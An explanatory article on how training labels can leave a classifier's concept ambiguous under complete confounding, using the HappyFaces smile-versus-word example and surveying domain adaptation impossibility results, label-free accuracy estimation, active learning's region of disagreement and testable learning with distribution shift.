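# When unlabeled deployment data can reveal which concept a classifier learned

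## What does it mean for training data to leave a classifier's concept open?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. It might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or an email "spam" or "not spam". It learns its rule from examples that people have labeled. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels. Developers then usually test the classifier on labeled examples that they kept out of training. If it does well, they deploy it on new inputs, which arrive without labels.

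Held-out test examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so if two properties of the inputs always occur together in that collection, a classifier can rely on either one and pass the test. A well-known medical case comes close to this. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it. A classifier can do well on these images by detecting drains, but its accuracy then drops on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be new information. Some of the collapsed-lung images show no drain, so a classifier could still learn the difference from the labeled data, but the problem is harder when there are no such exceptions.

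### The face-and-word example

In 2022 Aligned AI, an Oxford company where the researcher Stuart Armstrong works, published a set of images for exactly this harder case. It announced them in a post called *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. (Goal misgeneralization is the failure in which a system carries the wrong goal from its training into new situations.) Each image in the set, HappyFaces, shows a face that either smiles or does not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labeled images, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face the word SAD. Two of the four possible combinations are therefore missing from training:

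| | Word is HAPPY | Word is SAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Face smiles** | in training, label "happy" | never in training |
| **Face does not smile** | never in training | in training, label "sad" |

Suppose that, after training, the classifier receives an image of an unsmiling face with HAPPY written on it. According to the post, an ordinary neural network might well output "happy", because the text is more prominent than the expression. That output is a mistake if the developers wanted the classifier to detect emotions, but correct if they wanted it to read text.

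A *feature* is a property of the input that a rule can use. The two features here are the face and the word, and each has two possible values. A *concept* is a rule that gives a label to every possible input, including inputs that were not in the training data. A *candidate concept* is a concept that fits all the training labels.

How many candidate concepts are there? A rule that uses only the face and the word has to fill in one label for each of the four cells above. With two labels to choose from, that makes 2⁴ = 16 rules. The training labels fix two of the cells and say nothing about the other two, so 2² = 4 rules survive:

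| Candidate concept | Smiling face, word SAD | Unsmiling face, word HAPPY |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | happy | sad |
| Word | sad | happy |
| Smile OR word | happy | happy |
| Smile AND word | sad | sad |

The OR rule outputs "happy" if the image has at least one of the two signs of happiness, and the AND rule does so only if it has both. There is no fifth rule, because the four rows cover every way to fill two cells when each can hold either of two labels.

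The HappyFaces post names only the smile rule and the word rule, but the other two could also be useful. A picture library that collects anything cheerful would want OR, and an advertiser who insists that the face match the slogan would want AND. The smile and word rules give different labels to both unseen combinations, while smile and AND differ only on a smiling face with the word SAD. So if new images included frowning faces with the word HAPPY but no smiling faces with the word SAD, they would distinguish smile from word but not smile from AND.

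Only four rules fit because there are only two features. Suppose a third two-valued feature also matched the others in training, such as a yellow background behind every smiling face and a blue one behind the rest. Training would then show two of eight combinations, and 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit. With continuous features, there is no limit to the number of rules that can fit. In a toy task from Lee and colleagues, the inputs are points on a plane, and the labeled points lie only in two diagonally opposite quadrants. Any straight line that separates those quadrants fits the labels, whether it is vertical, horizontal or at a slant in between.

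Even what counts as a feature is partly a human choice. In AXRP's September 2022 interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gave the example of images that each show one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros labeled "zero" or two ones labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero would distinguish the images just as well, and so would hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong called the restriction to two candidates "a human judgment". Similarly, the count of four rules above is exact only if we describe the images by face and word, and it doesn't include everything else a neural network could pick up from the pixels.

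### Source data, deployment data and complete confounding

The *source data* are the labeled training data and the distribution they come from. The *deployment data* are the unlabeled inputs that arrive after training; many papers call their distribution the target distribution. Two features or two concepts show *complete confounding* on a distribution if they agree on every input it produces. For example, face and word show complete confounding on the HappyFaces source data.

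Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. A concept is a function C from inputs to labels. The source distribution p_S produces labeled inputs, and the target distribution p_T produces inputs only. Several concepts C₁, C₂, … have a correlation of exactly 1 under p_S and less than 1 under p_T. For concepts with two labels, a correlation of 1 under p_S means that they agree on every source input. Daniels and colleagues use the common name for this, "complete spurious correlation". The name is slightly misleading, because calling the word in the images "spurious" assumes that the developers wanted the classifier to learn the face, and nothing in the images or their labels supports that.

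An input to which at least two candidate concepts give different labels is a *separating input*. The share of deployment inputs that are separating is the *disagreement rate*:

r = P(Cᵢ(x) ≠ Cⱼ(x) for at least one pair i, j), with x drawn from p_T.

In the running example, the separating inputs are the images whose face and word conflict. The HappyFaces post calls these "cross type" images and calls their share of the new data, r, the "mix rate". If 10 of every 100 new images show such a conflict, r is 0.1. In the source data, the share is zero by construction.

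Confounding is complete only when the training data contain no exceptions. A single image of a smiling face with the word SAD and the label "happy" would eliminate the word rule and the AND rule. Daniels and colleagues point out that most earlier research on misleading correlations depends on labeled exceptions like this and gives them extra weight during training. Under complete confounding, those methods have no exceptions to weight. A reader of the HappyFaces post drew the contrast with Waterbirds, a 2020 image set in which water birds mostly, but not always, appear against water. More data of the same kind would not help, because a million more images of smiling HAPPY faces and unsmiling SAD faces would still fit all four rules.

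Tolerating a few errors does not help either. Lee and colleagues consider all the classifiers whose loss on the source distribution stays below some small ε, and observe that their predictions there are nearly identical, so no test on source data can give a reason to prefer one. If the loss is the share of wrong labels, two such classifiers can differ on at most 2ε of the source inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they differ. Their low source error does not constrain how they behave on other inputs.

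### Three questions that look like one

"Did the classifier learn the right thing?" sounds like one question. It is really three, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Whether the candidate concepts diverge on the deployment data depends only on the rules and the inputs, not on any trained classifier. They diverge exactly when r is greater than zero. Someone who already has face and word in mind can check this by looking through the new images for a conflict. This is much harder for an algorithm that starts from raw pixels with no list of features, and there are limits to what it can learn from inputs alone.

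The *learned concept* is the candidate whose labels match the trained classifier's outputs. Images where face and word match can't reveal it, because all four candidates give them the same label. On separating images, one can compare the outputs with the table of candidates. A classifier that outputs "sad" for smiling faces with SAD, and "happy" for unsmiling faces with HAPPY, labels images by the word. This comparison doesn't require correct labels. It can also fail to identify a concept, since a network's output on conflicting images might change with the size of the lettering, in which case none of the four rows describes it.

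**Which concept was intended?** The *intended concept* is the candidate that the people who made the labels had in mind. Suppose a classifier follows the word perfectly on a deployment stream with r = 0.1. It is always right if its developers wanted it to read text, but wrong on one image in ten if they wanted it to detect smiles. The images and outputs are the same in both cases, so identifying the intended concept requires other information, such as a person's label for a conflicting image.

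Under complete confounding, a classifier can have perfect accuracy on labeled test data while all three questions remain open. People easily confuse the questions because in ordinary machine learning, that accuracy seems to answer all of them.

### Where the problem got its names

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) popularized the term *underspecification* for this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which many solutions satisfy equally well. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar performance on held-out data from the training distribution. This definition is somewhat looser than requiring many rules that all fit the labels exactly. They also credit earlier work, including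 2019 papers on "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity", both of which refer to the existence of many models that perform almost equally well.

D'Amour and colleagues added a distinction between underspecification and a more familiar failure, which they call structural. Their example of a structural failure is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carry a doctor's judgment, which may draw on information that is not in the picture, so a classifier that ignores them is less accurate on the training distribution. In an underspecified problem, the intended concept and the shortcut are equally accurate on that distribution. D'Amour and colleagues describe the cause as a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference which means that some combinations of features have no chance of occurring in the training data. The two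 empty cells of the face-and-word table are an example.

D'Amour and colleagues kept the data and the type of model fixed, changed only arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that determines the random starting values), and compared the resulting models on tests outside the training distribution. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they found that models with equivalent held-out performance behaved differently on these tests. Even procedures identical except for the seed could yield different shortcuts, whereas a purely structural problem should produce the same defects in every run. So we can't tell from the dataset which concept a classifier learned, and each trained classifier needs its own check.

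Even if ten training runs all produce classifiers that follow the word, the training data may still have left the concept open. Lee and colleagues note that standard training tends to select the most salient features, and that the members of an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, share this bias. The ten networks may agree only because large letters are easy to learn.

Armstrong came to the problem from AI safety, and his terms describe a change over time. *Model splintering* happens when features that used to occur together no longer do, and *concept extrapolation* is the task of extending a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. According to *Concept extrapolation key posts*, an index of writing on the subject, the first phrase comes from a post titled "Model splintering: moving from one imperfect model to another". Franklin, Gorman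 and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, explain splintering to newcomers with the definition of death. For a long time a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain occurred together, so doctors could define death by the heart, which was easy to measure. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police robot that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

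The two terms are fairly compatible. Underspecification is present once training ends, whether or not a conflicting image ever arrives, and splintering happens when one does. Daniels and colleagues use both. They strictly define concept extrapolation as producing a classifier that reproduces the desired concept on the target distribution, using only labeled source data and unlabeled target data. They concede that under complete confounding, these data do not determine which concept is desired. They aim instead for a set of classifiers, one for each concept that fits the training labels but classifies the new inputs differently from the others. A person can then use a few labels to choose among them.

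## When can deployment inputs tell two candidate concepts apart?

For two candidate concepts A and B, such as the smile rule and the word rule in the running example, the disagreement rate is r = P(A(x) ≠ B(x)), where x is a random deployment input. Whether deployment inputs can tell A and B apart depends on whether r is zero and, if it isn't, on what people have besides the inputs.

### If the candidates never disagree

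If r = 0, A and B give the same label to every deployment input, except possibly on a set of inputs with total probability zero. Even a million correct labels for these inputs couldn't show which concept was intended, because any label that equals A(x) also equals B(x). The trained classifier's outputs don't help either, since outputs that always match A also always match B. A and B are therefore completely confounded in the deployment data, just as they are in the source data.

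For the same reason, the ambiguity does no harm while the inputs stay as they are. Let err_A(h) be the share of deployment inputs on which a classifier h differs from A, which is its error rate if A is the intended concept, and define err_B(h) likewise. When r = 0, err_A(h) = err_B(h) for every h. People who want to detect smiles could use a word-reading classifier for years without an error from the mix-up, until an image with a conflict turns up.

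*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this limit for diversification methods, which train several classifiers to fit the same labels but give different outputs on unlabeled inputs. In one of its datasets, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photo of a vehicle, and in training every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a truck. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues vary the "spurious ratio", the share of unlabeled images on which digit and vehicle lead to the same label, or 1 − r. As that ratio approaches 1, they expect the methods to drop to chance accuracy on test images that pair digits and vehicles at random. At a ratio of 1, no unlabeled image separates the two concepts, and a classifier that follows the digit is right about the vehicle in half of the test images.

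### If the candidates disagree but no labels arrive

If the two rules conflict on some deployment images, anyone who can apply both will see the conflict but won't learn from it which rule the labelers had in mind. Two worlds could differ only in whether the labelers meant the smile or the word, and the images would be the same in both.

1. The source images have the same distribution in both worlds. Their labels are also the same, because the two rules agree on every source image.
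2. The deployment images have the same distribution in both worlds, and they carry no labels.
3. The observed data as a whole therefore have the same distribution in both worlds.
4. Any procedure for guessing the intention starts from these data, perhaps with some random numbers added, so its answers have the same distribution too.

If a procedure outputs "smile" with probability 0.7 in the smile world, it also does so with probability 0.7 in the word world, where that output is wrong. Its probabilities of being correct in the two worlds sum to at most 1, so in one of them it does no better than a coin toss. In statistical terms, the intended concept is not *identifiable* from these data, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not reveal it.

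The step most open to challenge is the second. People who want a smile detector may well use it on different images from people who want a text reader, and then the images are some evidence of the purpose. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, allow for this with a probability distribution π over triples (p, q, f), where p is the source distribution of inputs, q is the deployment distribution and f is the correct labeling rule. With unlimited samples, the learner knows p, q and the labels that f gives to source inputs. In their formula for the learner's updated beliefs, rules that contradict the source labels get probability zero, and the other rules keep their relative weights. For two candidates that both fit, this gives

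P(A | data) / P(B | data) = π(A | p, q) / π(B | p, q).

The source labels no longer appear on the right-hand side. If π also treats the correct rule as independent of the input distributions, the data leave the odds unchanged. The odds can change only if the learner's prior beliefs connect the correct rule with the kinds of inputs that arrive, and such assumptions can weaken the impossibility result.

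### The price of not knowing

How many errors does this ambiguity cause? A classifier h gives only one label to a separating input, so there it must differ from at least one of A and B. For every input x,

1[A(x) ≠ B(x)] ≤ 1[h(x) ≠ A(x)] + 1[h(x) ≠ B(x)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is a triangle inequality: the distance from A to B is at most the distance from A to h plus the distance from h to B. Averaging over the deployment inputs gives

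r ≤ err_A(h) + err_B(h).

Whichever classifier the developers deploy, its error rates against the two candidates sum to at least r, so at least one of those rates is r/2 or higher, and the developers don't know which.

With r = 10%, 100 of every 1,000 images show a conflict between face and word. We assume the classifier labels the other 900 correctly. If it follows the face, it makes no errors in the smile world and 100 in the word world. If it follows the word, these counts are reversed. If it tosses a fair coin for each conflicting image, it makes about 50 errors in either world, an error rate of 5%, or r/2. The OR rule has the same error rate without randomness if the conflicts split evenly between smiling faces with SAD and unsmiling faces with HAPPY.

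These compromises show that r/2 is the best bound available without further assumptions, but they are odd classifiers to deploy. The coin-tossing classifier has the lowest possible worst-case error, yet it follows neither concept and gets about half the conflicts wrong in both worlds.

A classifier that follows either candidate exactly makes errors on at most a share r of the inputs, whichever concept the labelers intended. The unlabeled inputs can therefore show how much the ambiguity matters, even though they can't show which concept was intended. If r is one in a million, most developers can accept the ambiguity unless the affected images are very important.

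Dong and colleagues object to worst-case analysis in general, because it gives so much weight to hard but rare cases. They study the average error instead, and show that the best learner gives each input its most probable label. Suppose the learner believes with probability w that A is correct and otherwise that B is. The best learner then makes no errors where A and B agree, and on each separating input it errs with probability min(w, 1 − w). Its average error is

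r × min(w, 1 − w).

With r = 10%, this is again 5% at w = 0.5 and falls to 1% at w = 0.9. All of the improvement comes from the prior belief, which a developer cannot check against the observed data. If the developer is 90% sure of the smile rule but the labelers meant the word, the error rate is 10%.

Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound from the entropy of the predicted labels, a measure of how uncertain those labels are. For two equally likely candidates at r = 10%, the average entropy is 0.1 bits and their bound for two-label problems is 0.5%, a tenth of the true minimum of 5%. The bound may be more useful in problems where nobody can list the candidates, but here the triangle inequality is simpler and tighter.

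### Getting part of the way

Suppose the OR and AND rules are candidates again, and the deployment data include smiling faces with SAD but no unsmiling faces with HAPPY. A single correct label on a smiling face with SAD eliminates two of the four candidates. The label "happy" leaves the smile and OR rules, while "sad" leaves the word and AND rules.

More labels would not narrow down the candidates further, because smile and OR differ only on unsmiling faces with HAPPY, and this stream contains none. The classifier's outputs have the same limitation. If it outputs "happy" for every smiling face with SAD, people can conclude that it follows either smile or OR on this stream, but they can't tell which.

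This is *partial identification*. In general, candidates that agree on every deployment input form a group. Labels can show which group contains the intended concept, and the classifier's outputs can show which contains the learned one, but neither can distinguish concepts within a group. The disagreement rate within a group is zero, so the remaining ambiguity causes no errors on these inputs.

Each unseen combination that starts to arrive doubles the number of groups and halves their size. With a third two-valued feature, such as the background color, there are six unseen combinations and 64 candidate rules. If two of the six arrive, there are four groups of 16 rules. Labels can identify a single rule only once all six have arrived.

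### What each kind of access can settle

The table below assumes that the deployment data contain some separating inputs. "Up to a group" means that the data can narrow the candidates only to a group whose members agree on every deployment input.

| What people can examine | Do the candidates diverge? | Which concept did the classifier learn? | Which concept did the labelers intend? |
|---|---|---|---|
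| Inputs only | Yes, for candidates that someone can apply to the inputs | Not settled | Not settled |
| Inputs and the classifier's outputs | Same as above | Settled up to a group, if someone can apply the candidates to separating inputs | Not settled |
| Inputs and correct labels | Same as above | Not settled | Settled up to a group, under the same condition |
| Inputs and the classifier's internals | Same as above | Settled in principle, even within a group | Not settled |

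Suppose 100 deployment images consist of 45 smiling faces with the word HAPPY, 45 unsmiling faces with SAD, 5 smiling faces with SAD, and 5 unsmiling faces with HAPPY. A classifier that follows the smile and one that follows the word would each output "happy" 50 times, so counting outputs can't tell them apart. To do that, a person has to apply both rules to one of the ten conflicting images and see which one matches the classifier's output, a step that is easy to overlook.

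That requires someone to have thought of both rules. A reviewer who never considered the lettering might see a smiling face classified as "sad" and dismiss it as a random mistake.

A classifier's internals are its weights and the values it computes from an input. The weights determine the output for every possible input, including images that never arrive, so in principle they can determine the learned concept even when r = 0, though people may not be able to work it out from the weights in practice. But even a perfect reading of the weights would not reveal the intended concept, because training starts from the observed data. By the two-worlds argument, it produces weights with the same distribution whichever concept the labelers meant.

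### The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Learning theorists proved results of this kind long before anyone published the face-and-word images. They call the problem *domain adaptation*. A learner is given labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs, and must produce a classifier that does well on the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that might guarantee success. Two of them refer to a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules that a learning method can output.

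- **Covariate shift.** The probability of each label, given the input, is the same in the source and the target. The face-and-word example satisfies this in both worlds, since neither the smile rule nor the word rule changes after training.
- **Similar inputs.** For any two rules in the hypothesis class, the share of inputs on which they disagree is nearly the same in the source and the target.
- **A good common rule.** At least one rule in the class has low error on both distributions. The smallest possible sum of the two errors is called λ, so this assumption requires a small λ.

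They proved that covariate shift together with only one of the other two assumptions, similar inputs or a good common rule, is not enough. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labeling function satisfies the assumptions but, with probability at least 1/2, leaves the learner with a target error of at least 1/2. The theorem for similar inputs covers every hypothesis class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. (The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.) The theorem for a good common rule requires a region of inputs where the rules label more than two different sets as 1, each nested in the next. Threshold rules on a line, which give 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it, meet this condition.

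The proof again uses two worlds. Ben-David and colleagues place points at small equal steps along a line. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even-numbered points. One candidate labels every even point 1, and the other labels every even point 0. Both fit all the source labels, but they disagree on every target input, so r = 1. The target errors of any classifier against the two candidates therefore sum to exactly 1, so its error against at least one of them is at least r/2, which is the 1/2 in the theorem. The construction also satisfies the assumption of similar inputs, because odd and even points alternate so finely that any two threshold rules disagree about equally often on source and target.

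To get a good common rule instead, they confine the alternating points to a short stretch at the end of the line, which contains all the target inputs but only a few of the source inputs. For each candidate, some threshold rule now has low error on both distributions, but the threshold differs between the candidates, and the learner can't tell which candidate is correct.

Similar inputs and a good common rule are enough when both hold. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) restates an earlier bound, under which the target error of any rule in the class is at most its source error, plus λ, plus the largest gap between how often two rules disagree on the target and how often they disagree on the source. If the class contains only the four face-and-word rules, source error and λ are both zero. The largest gap comes from smile and word (or OR and AND), which never disagree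 on source images but disagree on a share r of deployment images. The bound therefore reduces to r, the same upper limit as before.

One popular way to use unlabeled target inputs is to give more weight to the source examples that most resemble them. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two tasks with identical source data and target inputs but different target labels, which the learner never sees. Compared with ordinary training, reweighting lowers the target error from near 1 to nearly 0 in one task, but raises it from a low level to nearly 1 in the other. The unlabeled inputs therefore change the result of training, but without further assumptions nobody can tell whether the change is an improvement.

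### When unlabeled inputs do help

In these constructions, source and target inputs don't overlap where it matters. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, looked at a much friendlier case and still found a serious obstacle. They assumed covariate shift. They also assumed that every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target, and that the learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 containing a rule with zero target error. Let s be the number of labeled source examples and t the number of unlabeled target inputs. According to Ben-David's statement of the theorem, for every finite set X of possible inputs there is such a class for which no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

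s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|), where ε + δ < 1/2.

For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, |X| is 2¹⁰⁰. With ε = δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least about 870 trillion examples. Urner (2013) concluded in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* that reweighting methods in general need unrealistically large samples.

This obstacle differs from complete confounding, where no amount of source data can identify the intended concept. If every target input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target, two rules that disagree on 10% of target inputs must disagree on at least 5% of source inputs, so enough labeled source data would eventually eliminate one of them. The intended concept is then identifiable, but the amount of data needed can be impractically large.

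In some settings, Ben-David and Urner also found algorithms that nearly match the lower bound. These algorithms need mostly unlabeled target inputs, and only as many labeled examples as ordinary learning requires. Ben-David gives an example of how unlabeled inputs can help. The learner must output a straight line through the center of a square, but no line fits the source labels well, and many are equally bad. The best choice depends on which part of the square contains most of the target inputs, which the learner can find out only from target inputs. It can give each target input the label of the nearest source example and then fit a line to the result.

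In that example, the unlabeled inputs show *where* accuracy matters, but the labels still come from nearby source examples. This doesn't help much with a smiling face with the word SAD. Its nearest source example might be a smiling face with HAPPY or an unsmiling face with SAD, depending on how much weight the distance measure gives to the face and the lettering, so choosing the measure amounts to choosing between the candidates.

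### Accuracy without labels

Developers who can't find out which concept was right might still want to estimate how accurate their classifier is on the new inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, studied this problem with labeled source data and unlabeled target data. They proved that without restrictions on how the target may differ from the source, identifying a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best possible classifier. Every estimation method therefore depends on assumptions about the shift, whether or not its designers state them.

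At r = 10%, a classifier that follows the word is 100% accurate in the word world and 90% accurate in the smile world. The observed data have the same distribution in both worlds, so any estimate of its accuracy from those data is off by at least 5 percentage points in one of them. Conversely, a method that always estimated accuracy correctly could be applied to one classifier that follows the smile and another that follows the word. The one with 100% accuracy would match the intended concept on the deployment data, so the method would distinguish the two worlds, which the two-worlds argument shows is impossible.

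Garg and colleagues still report good results with their own method, Average Thresholded Confidence. It learns a threshold on the classifier's confidence and estimates accuracy as the share of unlabeled inputs above that threshold. In their experiments on image corruptions, re-collected datasets and new subpopulations, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is consistent with their theorem, since a method can work well on many real shifts if confidence tends to fall where errors rise. Under complete confounding, there is no reason to expect confidence to fall in this way. A network that has learned to read large, clear lettering may be just as confident on conflicting images as on the rest, and the method would then estimate an accuracy near 100% in both worlds.

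A safer alternative is to let the learner decline to output a classifier. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) define a learner that sees labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs, then either accepts and outputs a classifier or rejects. They assume that the correct rule belongs to a known class, but place no restriction on the test inputs. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have test error of at most ε, except with a small probability δ. To rule out learners that always reject, they also require the learner to accept with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

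Suppose the class contains both the smile rule and the word rule, r is 10% and the developers demand an error of at most 1%. No classifier can meet that demand against both rules, because its two errors sum to at least 10%. The learner sees the same data whichever rule is correct, and in each case it may wrongly accept with probability at most δ. It can therefore accept with probability at most 2δ, so it must almost always reject. Klivans and colleagues prove that if no rule in the class fits both distributions perfectly, even a learner that can reject cannot guarantee an error below the order of λ.

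## On which inputs can concepts that fit the training data still differ?

A learner that may reject must do so when the rules that fit its training labels disagree on too many deployment inputs. An algorithm needs a general method to find those inputs without a person's list of candidates. Learning theorists had already developed one to decide which inputs are worth labeling.

### The version space and the region of disagreement

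The *version space* V is the set of rules in a hypothesis class H that fit all the training labels. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) presented an algorithm that finds every rule consistent with the positive and negative examples given, and eliminates rules that new examples contradict. He discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy.

Every rule in V is a candidate concept, but V omits any candidate that H doesn't contain. The *region of disagreement* is the set of inputs to which at least two rules in V give different labels:

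DIS(V) = {x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁ and h₂ in V}.

If H contains every candidate people care about, these are the separating inputs, and the disagreement rate r is their share of the deployment data.

Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and H contains the threshold rules that give 0 below some cutoff and 1 from the cutoff upward. The largest training input labeled 0 is 0.3, and the smallest labeled 1 is 0.7. Any cutoff above 0.3 and up to 0.7 fits these labels, so the region of disagreement is the interval between 0.3 and 0.7. If the deployment inputs are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, 40% of them fall in this region. If none fall in it, all the fitting cutoffs agree on the label of every deployment input.

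### Why active learning asks for labels only inside the region

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which inputs people should label. An early paper, *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, describes a learner that works out where it might still misclassify inputs, and requests examples only from that "region of uncertainty". Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, gave their initials to the standard algorithm of this kind, CAL. As Hanneke (2011) explains in *Activized Learning*, it goes through the unlabeled inputs one at a time:

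1. If two rules in V disagree on the input, the algorithm requests its label and removes the rules that contradict the answer.
2. If all the rules in V agree on the input, the algorithm doesn't request a label, because it can infer one.

The inferred labels are correct as long as people label correctly and the intended concept belongs to H. Correct labels never rule out the intended concept, so it stays in V, and any label that all the rules in V agree on is the intended one.

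If the intended concept is outside H, the algorithm can skip the input that would reveal this. Suppose H contains only the smile rule and the AND rule, but the labelers meant the word. Both rules give "sad" to an unsmiling face with HAPPY, so CAL never requests a label for such an image, although the labelers would have answered "happy". It does request a label for a smiling face with SAD. The labelers answer "sad", which eliminates the smile rule and leaves only the AND rule.

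CAL can save many labels when H does contain the intended concept. In the threshold example, a label at 0.5 halves the region, and ten labels at successive midpoints reduce its width from 0.4 to about 0.0004. CAL also requests labels away from the midpoint, such as at 0.31, which may eliminate very few cutoffs. But if inputs are uniform, about a third of those in the region fall in its middle third, and a label there removes at least a third of the region. The region therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of labels.

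### How quickly the region shrinks

For other classes, the region can shrink much more slowly. In 2007 Hanneke introduced the *disagreement coefficient* to measure this. For a rule f, let B(f, ρ) be the set of rules in H that differ from f on at most a share ρ of the inputs. The coefficient is

θ_f(ε) = the largest value of P(DIS(B(f, ρ))) / ρ over all ρ > ε, or 1 if that is larger.

If f is the correct rule, B(f, ρ) contains the rules with an error rate of at most ρ. The coefficient compares ρ with the size of the region where these rules disagree. It is larger when different rules make their errors in different places.

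Hanneke works out the coefficient for uniform inputs between 0 and 1. Threshold rules within ρ of the correct one have cutoffs at most ρ to its left or right. They disagree only within a region at most 2ρ wide, so the coefficient is 2. For rules that give 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it, the coefficient is the larger of 4 and one divided by the correct interval's length. A correct interval of length 0.01 therefore gives 100. A rule that gives 1 at only a single point differs from the correct one on 1% of inputs, and because that point can be anywhere, such rules disagree with each other on every input. If the correct interval is a single point, the coefficient is 1/ε, the largest value possible.

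A bound on the coefficient gives a bound on the number of labels that CAL needs, up to logarithmic factors. Theorists still use the coefficient this way. For example, *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on it for decision trees.

### A large region with small disagreements

A large region of disagreement doesn't have to mean large errors. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely deployment inputs, and each rule in H gives 1 to a different one of them and 0 to the rest. If the training data contain ten of these inputs, all with label 0, then 990 rules remain in V, and they disagree somewhere on the other 990 inputs, or 99%. Yet any two of these rules differ on only two inputs, or 0.2%. A developer could pick any of the 990 rules and have an error rate of at most 0.2%, but might need hundreds of labels to find the right one with CAL.

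*The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) gives a similar example with n rules, each of which differs from the correct rule on a separate 1/n of the inputs. With n = 100, each rule has an error rate of 1%, but the disagreement region covers all the inputs and the disagreement coefficient is 100.

With only two candidates, the share of deployment inputs in the region equals the disagreement between the pair. With more candidates, the share is at least as large as the disagreement between any pair in V, and it can be larger. In the threshold example, the share is about equal to the largest disagreement between a pair, because a cutoff just above 0.3 and one at 0.7 disagree on nearly the whole interval. In the single-point example, the region contains 99% of inputs, but no pair disagrees on more than 0.2%.

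The largest disagreement between any two rules in V limits the error. If two rules in V disagree on a share D of the deployment inputs, then by the triangle inequality from the two-candidate case, any classifier has an error rate of at least D/2 against one of them. If no pair disagrees on more than D and the intended concept is in V, a classifier that follows any rule in V has an error rate of at most D. The size of the region also gives an upper limit, but it can be hundreds of times too high.

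Pairwise disagreement is also the basis of the *discrepancy* between two distributions. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, define it as

disc(p_S, p_T) = the largest value of |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)| over all pairs h₁, h₂ in H,

where P_S and P_T are the shares of source and deployment inputs. It closely resembles the distance that Ben-David and colleagues used in 2010, and their assumption of similar inputs requires it to be small.

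However, discrepancy covers all pairs of rules in H, including rules that the training labels have already eliminated. Suppose the source in the single-point example consists of the ten training inputs, all equally likely. Two rules that each mark a different one of those ten disagree on 20% of source inputs but only 0.2% of deployment inputs. The discrepancy is therefore 19.8 percentage points, even though no two rules in V differ on more than 0.2% of either distribution.

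To avoid this, Chandrasekaran and colleagues define a *localized* discrepancy, which compares the trained classifier only with rules in a chosen neighborhood around it. In the threshold example, if the trained classifier's cutoff is 0.5 and the neighborhood is V, the classifier differs from every other rule in V on at most 20% of uniform deployment inputs, half the share that falls in the region. They also prove that computing the full discrepancy is hard in general, but give efficient localized tests for several classes.

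### Testable learning with distribution shift

The region of disagreement can help a learner decide whether to reject. Klivans and colleagues call their model *testable learning with distribution shift*, or TDS learning. In it, *soundness* requires that any classifier the learner accepts have deployment error at most ε. *Completeness* requires that the learner accept when source and deployment inputs have the same distribution. Each requirement may fail with probability at most δ.

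Klivans and colleagues give a general algorithm based on the region of disagreement, for the case in which H contains the correct rule:

1. Train a classifier f that, with high probability, differs from the correct rule on at most a very small share ε′ of source inputs.
2. Find the region where rules disagree with each other although each of them differs from f on at most ε′ of the source inputs.
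3. Measure the share of deployment inputs in that region. Reject if it is too large, and otherwise accept and output f.

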